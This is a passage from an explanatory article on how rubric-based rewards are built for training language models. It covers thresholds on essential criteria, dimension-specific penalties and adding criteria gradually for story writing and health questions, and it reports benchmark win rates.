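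The "right order" here meant ranking answers by how many criteria they met. The method therefore brings the reward closer to an equal-weight sum of the criteria, but meeting several minor criteria can still outweigh failing an important one.

### Withholding the reward

Yu and colleagues used a threshold like the one in the cold example. They trained a model to answer questions about images and scored its answers with rubrics that separated essential criteria from additional ones. An answer received no reward if it failed any essential criterion or only partly met two or more of them. Otherwise, its reward was the weighted sum.

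They compared this with rewarding only a correct final answer, using three sets of training questions. The average score on 15 tests rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These gains can't be attributed to the threshold, because the rubrics also gave credit for intermediate steps, the researchers changed the scoring in other ways, and their main experiments didn't test the threshold separately.

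Strict rules may suit this setting better than the one Lv and colleagues studied. Programs checked many of the criteria, such as whether a number or a time was correct, and Yu and colleagues trained their judge until it scored 95% of criteria correctly. A threshold rejects fewer good answers when there are fewer scoring mistakes.

A threshold can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, because if every answer to a question fails, they all receive a reward of zero. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers had the same reward for every answer. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to behave safely, reduces this problem by penalizing only the dimension in which the agent broke a strict rule, so the other dimensions can still distinguish the answers.

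### Which quality earned the reward

An overall reward doesn't identify what the model did right. If a story gets a high score for its plot despite wooden dialogue, training makes both more likely. Over many stories the model may learn which one raised the score, but learning is slow and noisy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that rubric rewards have the same problem once they combine many criteria into one number.

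To address this, the researchers introduce the criteria gradually. At first, an AI judge compares stories on a single criterion, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The researchers add another criterion after every 100 training steps. The newest one gets half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, each older one counts for 12.5%. The reward is still a weighted sum, but most changes in it now come from the quality the model is learning.

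The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the method assumes that judging a story is easier than writing one. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having the model pick the best of several of its own stories. According to a stronger AI judge, these picks were better than stories the model wrote in a single attempt. The method also assumes that the frozen copy can judge each criterion separately, and that someone can write a suitable list of criteria by hand.

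A further assumption, that improving on one criterion improves the whole story, held only for a while. When the researchers trained models on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept rising, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, so they added a new criterion every 100 steps.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare the trained model with one trained on the whole rubric at once, so the human evidence doesn't show how much the gradual approach helped. An AI judge did make that comparison. The figures below are win rates against the untrained model on FictionBench, a test of story writing.

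| | Judge scores each story | Judge compares stories |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria added one at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

For stories, most of the gain came from comparing instead of scoring, and adding criteria gradually helped only when combined with comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simpler way to change the target, which is to leave out criteria at random during training. When Motwani and colleagues tried a version of this with scores, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7%.

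The pattern was different for health questions. Training on a whole rubric at once improved HealthBench scores by 8.3%, while adding criteria gradually improved them by 13.4% when the judge scored answers individually and 14.6% when it compared them. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparisons added little over individual scores because health criteria are easier to check. A judge can tell whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer, but can more easily judge whether a story has a clear plot by comparing it with a second story.
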